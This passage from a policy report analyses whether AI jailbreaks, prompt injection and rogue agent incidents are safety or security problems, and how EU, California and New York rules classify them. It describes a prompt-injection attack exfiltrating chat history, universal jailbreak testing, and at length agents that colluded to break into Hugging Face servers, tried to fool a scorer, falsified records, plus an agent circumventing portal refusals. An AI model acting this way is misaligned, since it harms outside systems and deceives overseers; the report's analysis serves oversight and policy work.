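Lin and colleagues sort misuse by the user's intentions, putting the patient who trusts bad medical advice under safety and the person who deliberately manipulates a chatbot under security. The distinction is clear enough when an investigator knows what the user wanted, but a safeguard usually has to work without knowing. Suppose a worried parent, a crime novelist and a poisoner all ask a chatbot how much of a common painkiller would kill an adult. A model that declines to give a figure and suggests calling a poison helpline treats all three alike. Sorting by intention would class that response as a safety measure for the parent and a security measure for the poisoner. The same difficulty appears in Lin and colleagues' summary of chatbot risks, which lists avoiding "inherently harmful instructions" under safety and preventing intentional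 misuse under security, although refusing to explain how to make a nerve agent does both.

The target test avoids the problem by ignoring intent, which the cause test takes into account. But intent affects which safeguards work. A warning might be enough for the parent, but the poisoner would ignore it, so a company that can tell them apart can protect people better. This is the best argument for account checks, and it explains why security staff want to know who is asking as well as what they are asking.

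In the Cisco report, Chang and colleagues define AI security as ensuring accountability and protecting AI systems from "unauthorized use, availability attacks, and integrity compromise". They define AI safety as helping to ensure that systems behave ethically, reliably, fairly, transparently and in line with human values. Most companies forbid customers to seek help with weapons, so case (b) seems to count as "unauthorized use" and therefore as a security problem.

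Whether Cisco's definition covers misuse depends on what "unauthorized" means. A thief with a stolen password has no authority to use the system. A paying customer who asks a forbidden question has an account but is using it for a forbidden purpose. On the narrow reading, the definition covers the thief but not the customer.

In practice, Chang and colleagues divide the case as Qi and colleagues do. They file jailbreaks among the 40 attack techniques in their security list, and the resulting weapons advice among the kinds of harmful content in their safety list. They also recommend checking whether each technique can produce each kind of content. Cisco sells security products, so it has a commercial reason to define security broadly. But keeping separate lists has a practical advantage, because a tester who finds a weapons recipe without using any attack technique can still record it.

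### Prompt injection

The tests agree more on a related problem, prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page or an email. The victim is the user, whose own request may be innocent. Qi and colleagues cite a 2024 demonstration in which planted text could make Amazon's Q, an assistant for businesses, show a malicious link during a chat. If the user clicked the link, it sent her chat history to the attacker.

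Under the cause test, this is a security incident because somebody intended the harm. It is also a security incident under the target test, because the attacker took over the system and stole data it was supposed to keep confidential. There is some doubt, because the assistant also harmed the user, who is a person in the outside world. But few people would call the incident only a safety failure.

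In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, so the company is trying to stop its own customer, whereas in prompt injection an outsider interferes with what the user and the company both want. Security specialists have long experience of both problems, since banks have to protect customers from thieves and also catch customers who launder money. But the person harmed by a jailbreak may never have heard of the company.

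Writers don't always distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking. Lin and colleagues describe an attacker who uses "prompt injection" to make a model ignore its own filters, which this report would call a jailbreak. The Cisco taxonomy uses "direct" prompt injection for cases where a user's own requests override a system's instructions or safety limits. A company's figures on prompt injection may therefore include attacks by its customers as well as attacks on them.

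### What the tests have found

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the British AI Security Institute said it had found universal jailbreaks, techniques that work across a range of harmful requests, in every system it tested. By the strict standard of security research, in which one successful attack discredits a defence, every system had failed.

The institute also recorded how long its experts needed to find such a jailbreak, with more encouraging results. For biological misuse, the time rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart. The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes a rise from minutes to several hours.

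Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about UK AISI's tests, gives more detail.

| Comparison | Less resistant | More resistant | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models about six months apart | 10 minutes | 7 hours | About 40 |
| One model, other harmful requests against biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 |
| Models with public weights against closed systems | | | About 15 |

The middle row shows that one model can be well defended against one kind of request and poorly defended against others. A company that says its model resists jailbreaks should therefore say which kinds of request it means.

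Davies attributes the improvement to effort and investment, not more capable models. For example, companies had added separate classifiers and trained models specifically to resist attack. A model's scores on ability tests explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted jailbreaks. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports the same conclusion from the institute, that differences usually come from how much a company spends on its defences.

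The time needed to break a safeguard is a useful compromise between the measures used by the safety and security professions. An average failure rate reveals little about how a safeguard holds up against a determined attacker, and a verdict of "broken" doesn't reflect whether the safeguard made the attack 40 times slower. Testing laboratories already rate some safes by how many minutes they withstand a burglar's tools, on the assumption that any safe will open eventually. A safeguard that takes seven hours to break would discourage most people who are merely curious, but seven hours is less than a day's work for one expert and hardly a barrier to a state or a well-funded terrorist group.

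The time needed to break a safeguard also depends on who is attacking and what tools they have. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software can do much of the search for jailbreaks, the number of expert hours needed to find one may overstate how well a system is protected.

Anthropic once invited the public to break a specialised defence, and participants succeeded after five days, more than 300,000 messages and roughly 3,700 hours of work, according to The Decoder's *US government forces Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Most of those messages presumably failed, so the defence would have looked excellent if judged by the share of attempts it blocked. But the participants found a universal jailbreak, and once one person publishes such a technique, others can use it without repeating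 that work.

Independent researchers reached a similar result. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that research involving one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on reporting software flaws, describes a UK AISI test that spring in which a universal jailbreak produced forbidden cyber-attack content for every request the testers tried.

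When Anthropic restored Fable 5 at the end of June, it said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for it. That claim deserves some caution because the model had been open to the public for only three days. Anthropic also says that researchers from US CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", though this is Anthropic's summary of the agency's opinion rather than the agency's own report.

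All these safeguards depend on the developer's control of the model, which ends when someone else has the weights. One alternative is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute assessed this method on protein models with public weights. It found the method effective and selective, but not necessarily durable if someone trained the model further. Qi and colleagues' argument hardly applies to this method, because there is no guardrail to break. The relevant question is whether the model can do harm, as in the safety reading.

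### Who tests, who finds out and what counts as fixed

If misuse is a safety problem, the natural tester for a model is an expert in the harm, such as a chemist who can tell whether a recipe would work. If it is a security problem, the natural tester is someone good at breaking systems. Either alone could miss something important. The chemist might ask only plain questions and report that the model refused them all, without trying to get around the refusals. The attacker might get a long, confident recipe out of the model and not notice that it is nonsense.

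UK AISI's specialists in attacking AI systems work voluntarily with Anthropic and OpenAI. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the aim as strengthening the security of the companies' systems. But in May 2025 UK AISI also published an example of a *safety case* for misuse safeguards, using the engineers' form of argument for a problem that involves a deliberate attacker.

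Whether misuse safeguards are called safety or security may matter most after a tester gets past one. By long-established custom in computer security, a researcher reports a flaw privately, gives the company a few months to fix it, and then publishes. The CERT Coordination Center, part of an American software institute, has arranged such agreements since 1988. Anyone who calls a jailbreak a vulnerability can ask for their report to be handled the same way.

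Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined the policies of 264 companies. They found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability programmes they run, which cover problems such as stolen data and access to other people's accounts. The Amazon Q flaw would probably qualify for such a programme, but a jailbreak that produces weapons advice would not. SpaceXAI directs reports about its models' behaviour to a separate safety address. Barton-Cooper wrote to it in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and says he received only an automated reply. Google lets users mark an answer as unsafe, but the form has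 no place to describe how they got it.

Researchers who report jailbreaks may also lack legal protection. Testing a model for harmful answers breaks most companies' rules, and security programmes' promises not to sue may not cover jailbreaks if the programme excludes them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have a stake in this, since they find and report jailbreaks themselves, and some of their evidence is personal experience. Their account still suggests that classifying a jailbreak as a "content problem" rather than a "vulnerability" can mean that nobody reads the report.

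Google treats jailbreaks differently from software flaws because it says fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, which would make a fixed publication deadline risky. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Anthropic takes a middle position, saying that software flaws are generally easier to find and repair than jailbreaks, but that no software is free of flaws either.

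OpenAI and Anthropic both pay outsiders for jailbreaks that concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but require them to sign confidentiality agreements that can last indefinitely. For cyber-attack jailbreaks of Fable 5, Anthropic set up an open programme without such an agreement, and researchers can publish after coordinating the timing. Both of Anthropic's programmes deal with misuse of its models, so the word "misuse" can't explain the difference. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute it to outside pressure after the export controls. Secrecy might also be more reasonable for weapons, because a defender can repair software but can't easily protect everyone from a nerve agent.

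British officials have tried to adapt computer security practices without deciding whether misuse safeguards are a matter of safety or security. Professional Security reports that the National Cyber Security Centre and UK AISI jointly proposed reward and disclosure programmes for what they call a "safeguard bypass", a phrase that uses neither "safety" nor "security". Unlike an ordinary software bug, which usually affects one company's product, a universal jailbreak may work on several companies' models. Confidentiality agreements make it unclear whether a researcher who has told one company may warn the others.

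The two professions also disagree about when a problem is solved. Anthropic says its new classifier blocks the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases. A safety engineer might call that fixed, especially as Anthropic adds that the remaining answers may not contain enough detail to help an attacker. A security engineer would consider repeated attempts. If each attempt had a 1% chance of getting through, a person who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The engineer would also want to know whether a slightly different technique still works, which the 99% doesn't measure. A repair can also create a new weakness, so a company may have to return to a problem it considered fixed. Its lawyers might still prefer a definite answer, because courts could ask whether the company followed best practice, and Qi and colleagues point out that the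 industry has no settled practice for defending models against such attacks.

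## AI agents that break into systems with no human attacker

Unlike a jailbreak, in which a person tries to get a model to do something the company has forbidden, an unprompted break-in (case (d)) has no human attacker. Such a break-in happened on a large scale in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing entered the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

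### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent receives a program with a known weakness and has to exploit it to retrieve a hidden code, called a flag. The agents were supposed to work separately and without the internet. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block this kind of activity because it wanted to measure everything the models could do.

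Some of the tasks may be impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents that got stuck found a way to leave messages for one another, and 93% of the tasks they discussed came from those 198. They were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as one of the other 700.

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents got into Hugging Face's production servers and reached credentials and a limited amount of private data. OpenAI let three outsiders study the incident on its premises for six days, without paying them. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which measures what AI agents can do, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems under control. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*,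 Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

By then the agents had little need for the answers, because they had worked out how to calculate the flags without solving the tasks, within four hours according to Greenblatt (2026). But they had also read the paper describing the test, and they expected an automated scorer to reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the main motive for the attack was probably to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers. OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online, although it also describes their preoccupation with the scorer. OpenAI's scorer didn't make the check that the agents were trying to get around, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

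Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and announced it the next day. On 26 August, OpenAI published its full account and Wijk and colleagues published theirs.

### What each party called it

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) uses the vocabulary of computer crime throughout. It reports an "intrusion" by an "attacker" or "adversary", about which the company had notified law enforcement. It mentions "safety" only in describing an obstacle to the investigation. When Hugging Face's staff asked commercial models to analyse the intruder's commands, the providers' safety guardrails blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the staff had to use a model with public weights on their own machines.

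At that point Hugging Face had good reason to think a person was behind the agents, and it wondered whether the attacker had used a jailbroken model. Its wording changed little after it learned otherwise. Its later technical timeline, quoted at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), still refers to about 17,600 "attacker actions".

OpenAI's wording changed more. Its first announcement, filed under "Security", described an "unprecedented cyber incident" (OpenAI, 2026). By late August it was describing the models' actions as "misaligned", and its technical report has separate chapters on the lessons for security and for alignment.

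| Who | When | Words for the event | Words for the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 16 July | Intrusion, unauthorised access, security incident | An attacker, an adversary, an autonomous agent system |
| OpenAI | 21 July | Security incident, cyber incident | Models "hyperfocused" on the test |
| OpenAI | 26 August | Incident, "warning shot" | Misalignment, cheating on tests, missing safeguards |
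| Wijk and colleagues | 26 August | Attack, hack, misalignment incident | Impossible tasks, a wish to fool the scorer |

OpenAI filed its July announcement under security, but printed with it a comment about safety from Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, which was the victim. Delangue said the incident showed that no single company working in secret would solve "AI safety". His company's business is sharing models openly, so he may have cared more about objecting to secrecy than about the choice of the word "safety".

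Others mixed the two vocabularies. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), written for corporate security chiefs, calls the event an attack and adds that no human directed it. Willison's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) combines the two in one phrase, "accidental cyberattack". The phrase contradicts itself under the cause test, but it is probably the clearest short description anyone has given.

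### Both tests from both sides

The target test gives two answers here because two systems were involved. Hugging Face had a security failure because something outside got into the system it had to protect, while OpenAI had a safety failure because it didn't protect the world from its own system. Both companies would be right to describe the incident their own way, but an official with one form to fill in has to choose between the two descriptions.

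From 13 to 19 July, agents also targeted OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. If "the system" means the model, this was again a system harming its surroundings. If it means OpenAI's whole research operation, the system harmed itself, which the SEMA framework allows for but the simple two-way target test doesn't.

The cause test seems easier to apply, since no person intended the harm. OpenAI's staff wanted the agents to attack software, but only inside the test environment. Under the cause test, the break-in was an accident and belongs under safety, even for Hugging Face. But as with the corrupted weights, the label would depend on how far the investigation had progressed. Hugging Face would have called the break-in a security matter on 16 July and a safety matter from 20 July, though its staff had to replace the same credentials either way.

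The break-in would also be a security matter under the cause test if the agents' own aims count. The agents were trying to get information they had no permission to see, and that aim is enough to make someone an adversary under Lin and colleagues' definition. This reading requires that "someone" can include a machine.

### Does an adversary have to be a person?

The people closest to the incident disagreed at first about what the agents were doing. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking", and quoted Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's investigation, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Carreira may be right that the agent didn't intend damage, but the August evidence counts against the claim that the agents didn't know they were hacking. Wijk and colleagues examined the reasoning the models wrote as they worked, and found that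 agents recognised the activity as out of scope and unethical, then joined because they expected it to help the group. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack took part.

A few agents refused. One wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical" and did not take part. Another stopped because it had no permission to harm outside systems, but continued when a different agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation.

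What a model writes may not show why it acts. The investigators also had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They warn that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and that they might not have noticed if it had misled them.

Defenders have to do the same things whatever the agent knew, so the case for treating it as an attacker doesn't depend on its knowledge. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends limited permissions, short-lived credentials and close monitoring, and describes the operator behind the intrusion as "human or model" because the moves were the same. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt its machines and replaced its credentials before it knew that no person was involved, and it would have gained nothing by waiting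 to find out.

The agents also responded to defences, which distinguishes attackers from accidents such as power cuts. In early July OpenAI rebuilt the shared service that agents had been using to exchange messages, which wiped out the messages. Within days the agents had found another way to use it. The worst-case formula fits this behaviour too, since it doesn't require the attacker to be human.

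In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues reviewed, agents had successfully falsified some entries in the records. These were all small trials, apparently aimed at the automated scorer and not at people. Investigators may therefore have to check whether an agent altered the records of its own actions, which is seldom a concern with an aircraft's flight recorder. In its technical report, OpenAI advises organisations to stop assuming that sophisticated intrusions need continuous human direction.

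One argument against calling the agent an attacker is that OpenAI can retrain its models, an option a bank doesn't have with burglars. Much of the problem behavior also started in training. OpenAI found that a model had sometimes earned rewards for getting around the limits of a task, which made it more likely to do so again. In one training exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received full credit. OpenAI now plans to reward agents for stopping or asking for help when a task is broken.

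OpenAI also reports that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the standing instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. OpenAI ran these experiments itself, and they were preliminary. Unlike with an ordinary adversary, the models' owner may be able to greatly reduce their attacks by changing their instructions. A company that thinks only of keeping intruders out could overlook this remedy. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

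The other objection is that treating the agent as the attacker can make OpenAI look like a second victim. The title of its July announcement, in which the two companies "partner to address" a security incident, encourages that impression. But OpenAI had warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI accepts that some of them should have led to an earlier response. Qi and colleagues suggested that an outsider's attack might weaken a developer's liability, but it would be perverse if an attack by the developer's own agent did the same.

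These two cases conflict less than they seem to, because the first is about how to build defences and the second is about who is responsible when they fail. A zoo designs a tiger's enclosure for an animal that will test the fence for gaps, which is a different job from designing a fence to withstand wind, but the zoo is still responsible if the tiger escapes. On this view, defenders can plan for an AI system as an adversary while its developer remains responsible for what it does. If anything, the developer has more responsibility than the zoo, because it made the system.

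The words "adversary" and "attack" suggest malice to most readers, as "cyberattack" does to Bengio and colleagues. Anyone who uses these words for an agent should probably add, as the Cloud Security Alliance did, that no person directed it.

### The Medicare portal

A smaller case from the same summer helps show how consistently people used the labels. On 18 June 2026, during an internal evaluation, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine requested information from a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The portal refused some of the requests, but the agent got around the refusals and reached files that weren't public. OpenAI says the files contained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it found no evidence of access to patient records.

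This is a clearer example of case (d) than the Hugging Face incident, because the task was only to look something up. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had asked the models to exploit software and had lowered their safeguards for that purpose.

The Australian government reacted much as Hugging Face had, although it knew from the start that there was no human intruder. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese spoke of unauthorised access, and the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-security and signals intelligence agency, joined the investigation. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said that the agent had chosen to "scale the fence", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. He also said that the Medicare system itself had "not been in any way compromised", so in his usage an intruder can get in without compromising anything. Lin and colleagues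 define a secure system as one that keeps its secrets, and this one had disclosed a few, though they were of little interest.

Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) groups the case with ordinary crimes by listing earlier "hacks in Australia", several of which exposed millions of people's personal records.

This time OpenAI used almost none of the security vocabulary of its July announcement. Its spokesperson said that a review of "misaligned model activity" had found the access, and that its models "took actions we did not intend". Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal* paraphrases the company as saying that it wasn't a deliberate attack. That is fair as a statement about OpenAI's staff, but less obviously true of the agent, which met a refusal and worked around it. Albanese said it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer".

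OpenAI's change in wording may have an innocent explanation, since by September it had spent weeks looking for misalignment, and the Medicare access was far less serious than the July break-in. But either test would classify the two events the same way. In both, the organisation whose system was entered called it unauthorised access, while OpenAI began with "security" in one case and "misaligned" in the other. METR has counted 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder, which calls them "misbehavior". That word covers both a faked result and a break-in, so using it avoids having to choose between "safety" and "security".

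Albanese made both arguments about adversaries. He wanted investigators to find out why the government's systems had failed to detect the breach, which is a usual question after a break-in. He also blamed OpenAI, which had known since August but told Australia only on 10 September. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that the company emailed its notice to a public mailbox for disclosures. Albanese called that unacceptable. An outside researcher might report a flaw in somebody else's website that way, but Albanese evidently expected to hear from OpenAI as the party responsible for the intruder.

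## How laws and company rules divide the duties

When Albanese complained about OpenAI's late email, he assumed that the company had a duty to warn Australia promptly. Legislators in the European Union, California and New York have written such duties for AI developers. To do so, they had to decide which harms fall under safety, which under security, and which under neither.

### Safety components and attackers in the EU AI Act

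The EU AI Act of 2024 puts its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a "safety component" of a regulated product, such as a lift. The original definition covered any component that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended this definition because legislators thought it left companies unsure and could make too many systems high-risk. ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* (2026) dates the new wording to 27 July. Under that wording, a component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Software meant only for convenience, efficiency or better performance doesn't meet this test.

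In a lift, an AI component that stops the doors when it detects someone in the doorway is a safety component, but one that predicts which floor people want is not. A component that adjusts the motor to save electricity is harder to classify. Its maker intends it for efficiency, but if its failure could injure passengers, it still meets the other half of the definition, which the amendment left unchanged.

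This is close to what engineers mean by safety, though it omits the environment, and it applies whether or not anyone intends harm. Article 15 covers attackers separately, in requiring accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity from high-risk systems (reprinted in Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act*, 2026). Robustness concerns errors and faults, which backups can help remedy, and cybersecurity concerns outsiders who exploit a system's weaknesses. A power cut that corrupts a model's weights is therefore a robustness problem, while sabotage of the same file is a cybersecurity problem. Under this division, a checksum serves robustness and an authentication code serves cybersecurity, a distinction Lin and colleagues would also draw.

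The Act protects "health, safety and fundamental rights", and discrimination falls under fundamental rights rather than safety or security. The hiring tool in case (e) is high-risk because the Act lists recruitment among its sensitive uses, not because the tool is a safety component. The rejected applicant loses little protection as a result, since the Act gives her kind of harm its own heading and its own duties, including checks for bias. However, the Omnibus postponed the requirements for such systems to 2 December 2027.

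### The two kinds of mitigation in the EU code

Other duties apply to companies that make the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary guide to meeting them, and its "Safety and Security" chapter has one commitment for safety and another for security.

Safety mitigations include filtering training data, filtering a model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse requests, and limiting access to vetted users. They must withstand jailbreaks and attempts to retrain the model. Security mitigations protect the model, and the buildings and computers that house it, from theft and unauthorised access or release. Each company must specify which attackers it intends to keep out, including its own staff and outsiders who don't work for a state.

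This division roughly follows the target test. Help with a weapon (case b) comes under safety even if the person uses a jailbreak, and stolen weights (case c) come under security. Account checks are a safety measure in the code, although they come from computer security. The Omnibus also treats misuse as a safety matter. It bans selling AI systems that foreseeably produce intimate images of real people without their consent, unless the provider has adequate "technical safety measures". Legislators list refusal training, filters and abuse detection as possible measures, and expect the measures to take account of users who try to get round them.

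Loss of control is mostly a safety matter in the code. The code's examples of safety mitigations include defences against a model that undermines its other safeguards. But the agents that took over one of OpenAI's research clusters could also count as an insider threat, in which case the security commitment would apply too.

Both commitments are meant to keep "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm to the public, at an acceptable level. The security commitment therefore ends once the company publishes or deletes the weights, and it doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. Theft of such a model might ruin its owner but would put the public in little more danger. The company's own security staff would still want to prevent the theft, so "security" covers less in the code than in their job.

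Readers tend to focus on the part of the chapter closest to their own field. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, refers to the code's "transparency, copyright, and safety obligations", with no mention of security. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, emphasises cyber security, physical security and insider risks.

### "Critical safety incidents" in California and New York

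California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, adopts something close to broad safety. It refers to catastrophic risks "from both malicious uses and malfunctions", such as AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. It limits its scope by the size of the harm instead of its cause. A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or would be a serious crime if a human did it.

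That last phrase avoids some of the argument about whether an AI agent can be an adversary, because a court can compare the agent's conduct with a human crime without deciding whether the agent felt malice. The court may still have trouble with theft, which usually requires intent.

Developers have to report any "critical safety incident", which can be any of the following:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
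- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

To an engineer, the first item is clearly a security matter, but the law classifies it as a "safety" incident. The law covers only a small part of what engineers would report, because an incident counts only if somebody has been hurt.

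In case (d), the Hugging Face break-in, nobody died or was injured, so only the last item on the list could fit. The agents falsified some records, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not deception of its own staff, so the exception might not apply. But lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether fooling an automated scorer amounts to deceiving a developer, or whether it shows a higher risk of catastrophe.

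In SB 53, "security" appears mostly as part of "cybersecurity" or "national security". Large developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they manage catastrophic risks, including their cybersecurity practices for unreleased model weights. They may black out passages to protect their cybersecurity, national security or public safety. Reports of critical safety incidents are exempt from California's public records law, so the contrast between open safety work and secret security work mostly disappears in this law.

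Discrimination is in neither category. The word "equitable" appears in SB 53 only in the plans for a public computing cluster meant to support AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". The patient with the wrong drug dose (case a) is also outside the reporting duty, unless the mistake is part of something much larger.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, shows how much legislators can change a duty without changing its name. In an early version, the New York Legislature's *A. 6453*, a "safety incident" included the theft, accidental release or escape of a model's weights if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths, even if nobody was hurt. The law firm Alston & Bird describes a later version that still counted unauthorised disclosure of the weights as an event that could increase that risk.

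New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with legislators, and signed the amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York Legislature's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended text, repeats California's four kinds of critical safety incident almost word for word, so a theft that only makes a disaster more likely no longer counts as one.

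The early New York bill also required a "safety and security protocol", as did an earlier draft of SB 53, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Both states later replaced the term with "frontier AI framework". The change seems to have made little difference, since the framework must still cover the protection of weights.

### The words in two companies' own rules

Developers wrote rules of this kind for themselves before any state required them. SB 53 makes the categories in those rules matter more, because a large developer that breaks its own published framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

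The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic has since replaced, set two standards for its more dangerous models. The deployment standard covered safeguards against misuse, such as classifiers, access controls and monitoring, while the security standard covered protecting the model weights from theft. Both were part of an "AI Safety Level", so security was one component of safety. For models able to automate a good deal of AI research, Anthropic also promised a separate written case that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment.

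The title of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses neither "safety" nor "security". Its April 2025 version sorted protections into safeguards against malicious users, safeguards against a misaligned model, and security controls. This is easier to follow than a simple split between safety and security because a reader can see whom or what each group is meant to stop. The framework covers only very large-scale harm, so it leaves out nearly all discrimination.

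METR (2025) published a template that developers can adapt. It draws mainly on the EU code and has separate headings for safety mitigations and security mitigations, followed by a shared heading for how well both work.

The table compares the rules. "Neither" means that the rules don't cover the harm under either word, though they may cover it elsewhere.

| Rules | Weight theft | Misuse | Loss of control | Discrimination |
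|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Security, as "cybersecurity" | Safety, if foreseeable and a danger to people or property | Safety, if failure endangers people or property | Neither; fundamental rights |
| EU code | Security | Safety | Mostly safety | Neither; fundamental rights |
| California, SB 53 | Safety incident if it leads to death or injury; otherwise only a cybersecurity item in the framework | Safety, if catastrophic | Safety, if it leads to death or injury, or if the model deceives its developer | Neither |
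| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California | Neither |
| Anthropic, 2025 policy | Security standard | Deployment standard | Separate case on misalignment | Neither |
| OpenAI, 2025 framework | Security controls | Safeguards against malicious users | Safeguards against a misaligned model | Neither |

The rules mostly treat misuse the same way, although it is the hardest case in theory. Those that use either word for it call it "safety", even though the person misusing the model intends harm. None of them applies the cause test to misuse. They differ more on weight theft, which looked like an easy case at the start.

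### One theft, three sets of rules

Suppose a developer earns more than $500 million a year and has trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It sells access to the model in California, New York and the EU, and has signed the EU code. On 1 March 2027 its staff discover that thieves have copied the weights, but nobody has been hurt yet.

In the EU, the developer has to report the theft to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Act's definition of a "serious incident" lists results such as death, serious damage to property and disruption of critical infrastructure, but not theft. The code, however, counts the copying out of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach and allows five days for a first report, so the first report is due by 6 March.

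The developer probably has to update its "Safety and Security Model Report" as well. In this report, the developer explains to the AI Office why the model's risks are acceptable. One reason will be that filters and account checks prevent misuse, but the stolen copy has neither. The company must send the new version within five business days of confirming the update.

In California and New York, the company doesn't have to file an incident report, because the theft of the weights hasn't resulted in death or injury. The company might still have broken its published framework, for example by not installing protections it promised, and the attorney general of either state could seek a penalty for that.

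Then the thieves use the model to attack a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The developer learns on 10 April that its stolen model was responsible. The theft is now a "critical safety incident" in both states.

| Jurisdiction | After the theft alone | After the death | Who receives the report | Word for the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | First report by 6 March | Further information on the same incident | AI Office | Serious incident; cybersecurity breach |
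| California | None | By 25 April (15 days) | Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident |
| New York | None | By 13 April (72 hours) | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Critical safety incident |

Both states also require faster reporting in emergencies. A developer that discovers a critical safety incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Read literally, this rule is nearly useless for stolen weights, because the theft isn't a critical safety incident until someone has been hurt. If the developer saw messages on 2 March in which the thieves planned the hospital attack, the danger would be imminent, but the 24-hour duty wouldn't have begun. A sensible company would call the police anyway, and other laws might oblige it to. California's legislators also asked for a liberal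 reading of SB 53, which might persuade a court to apply the rule before anyone is hurt.

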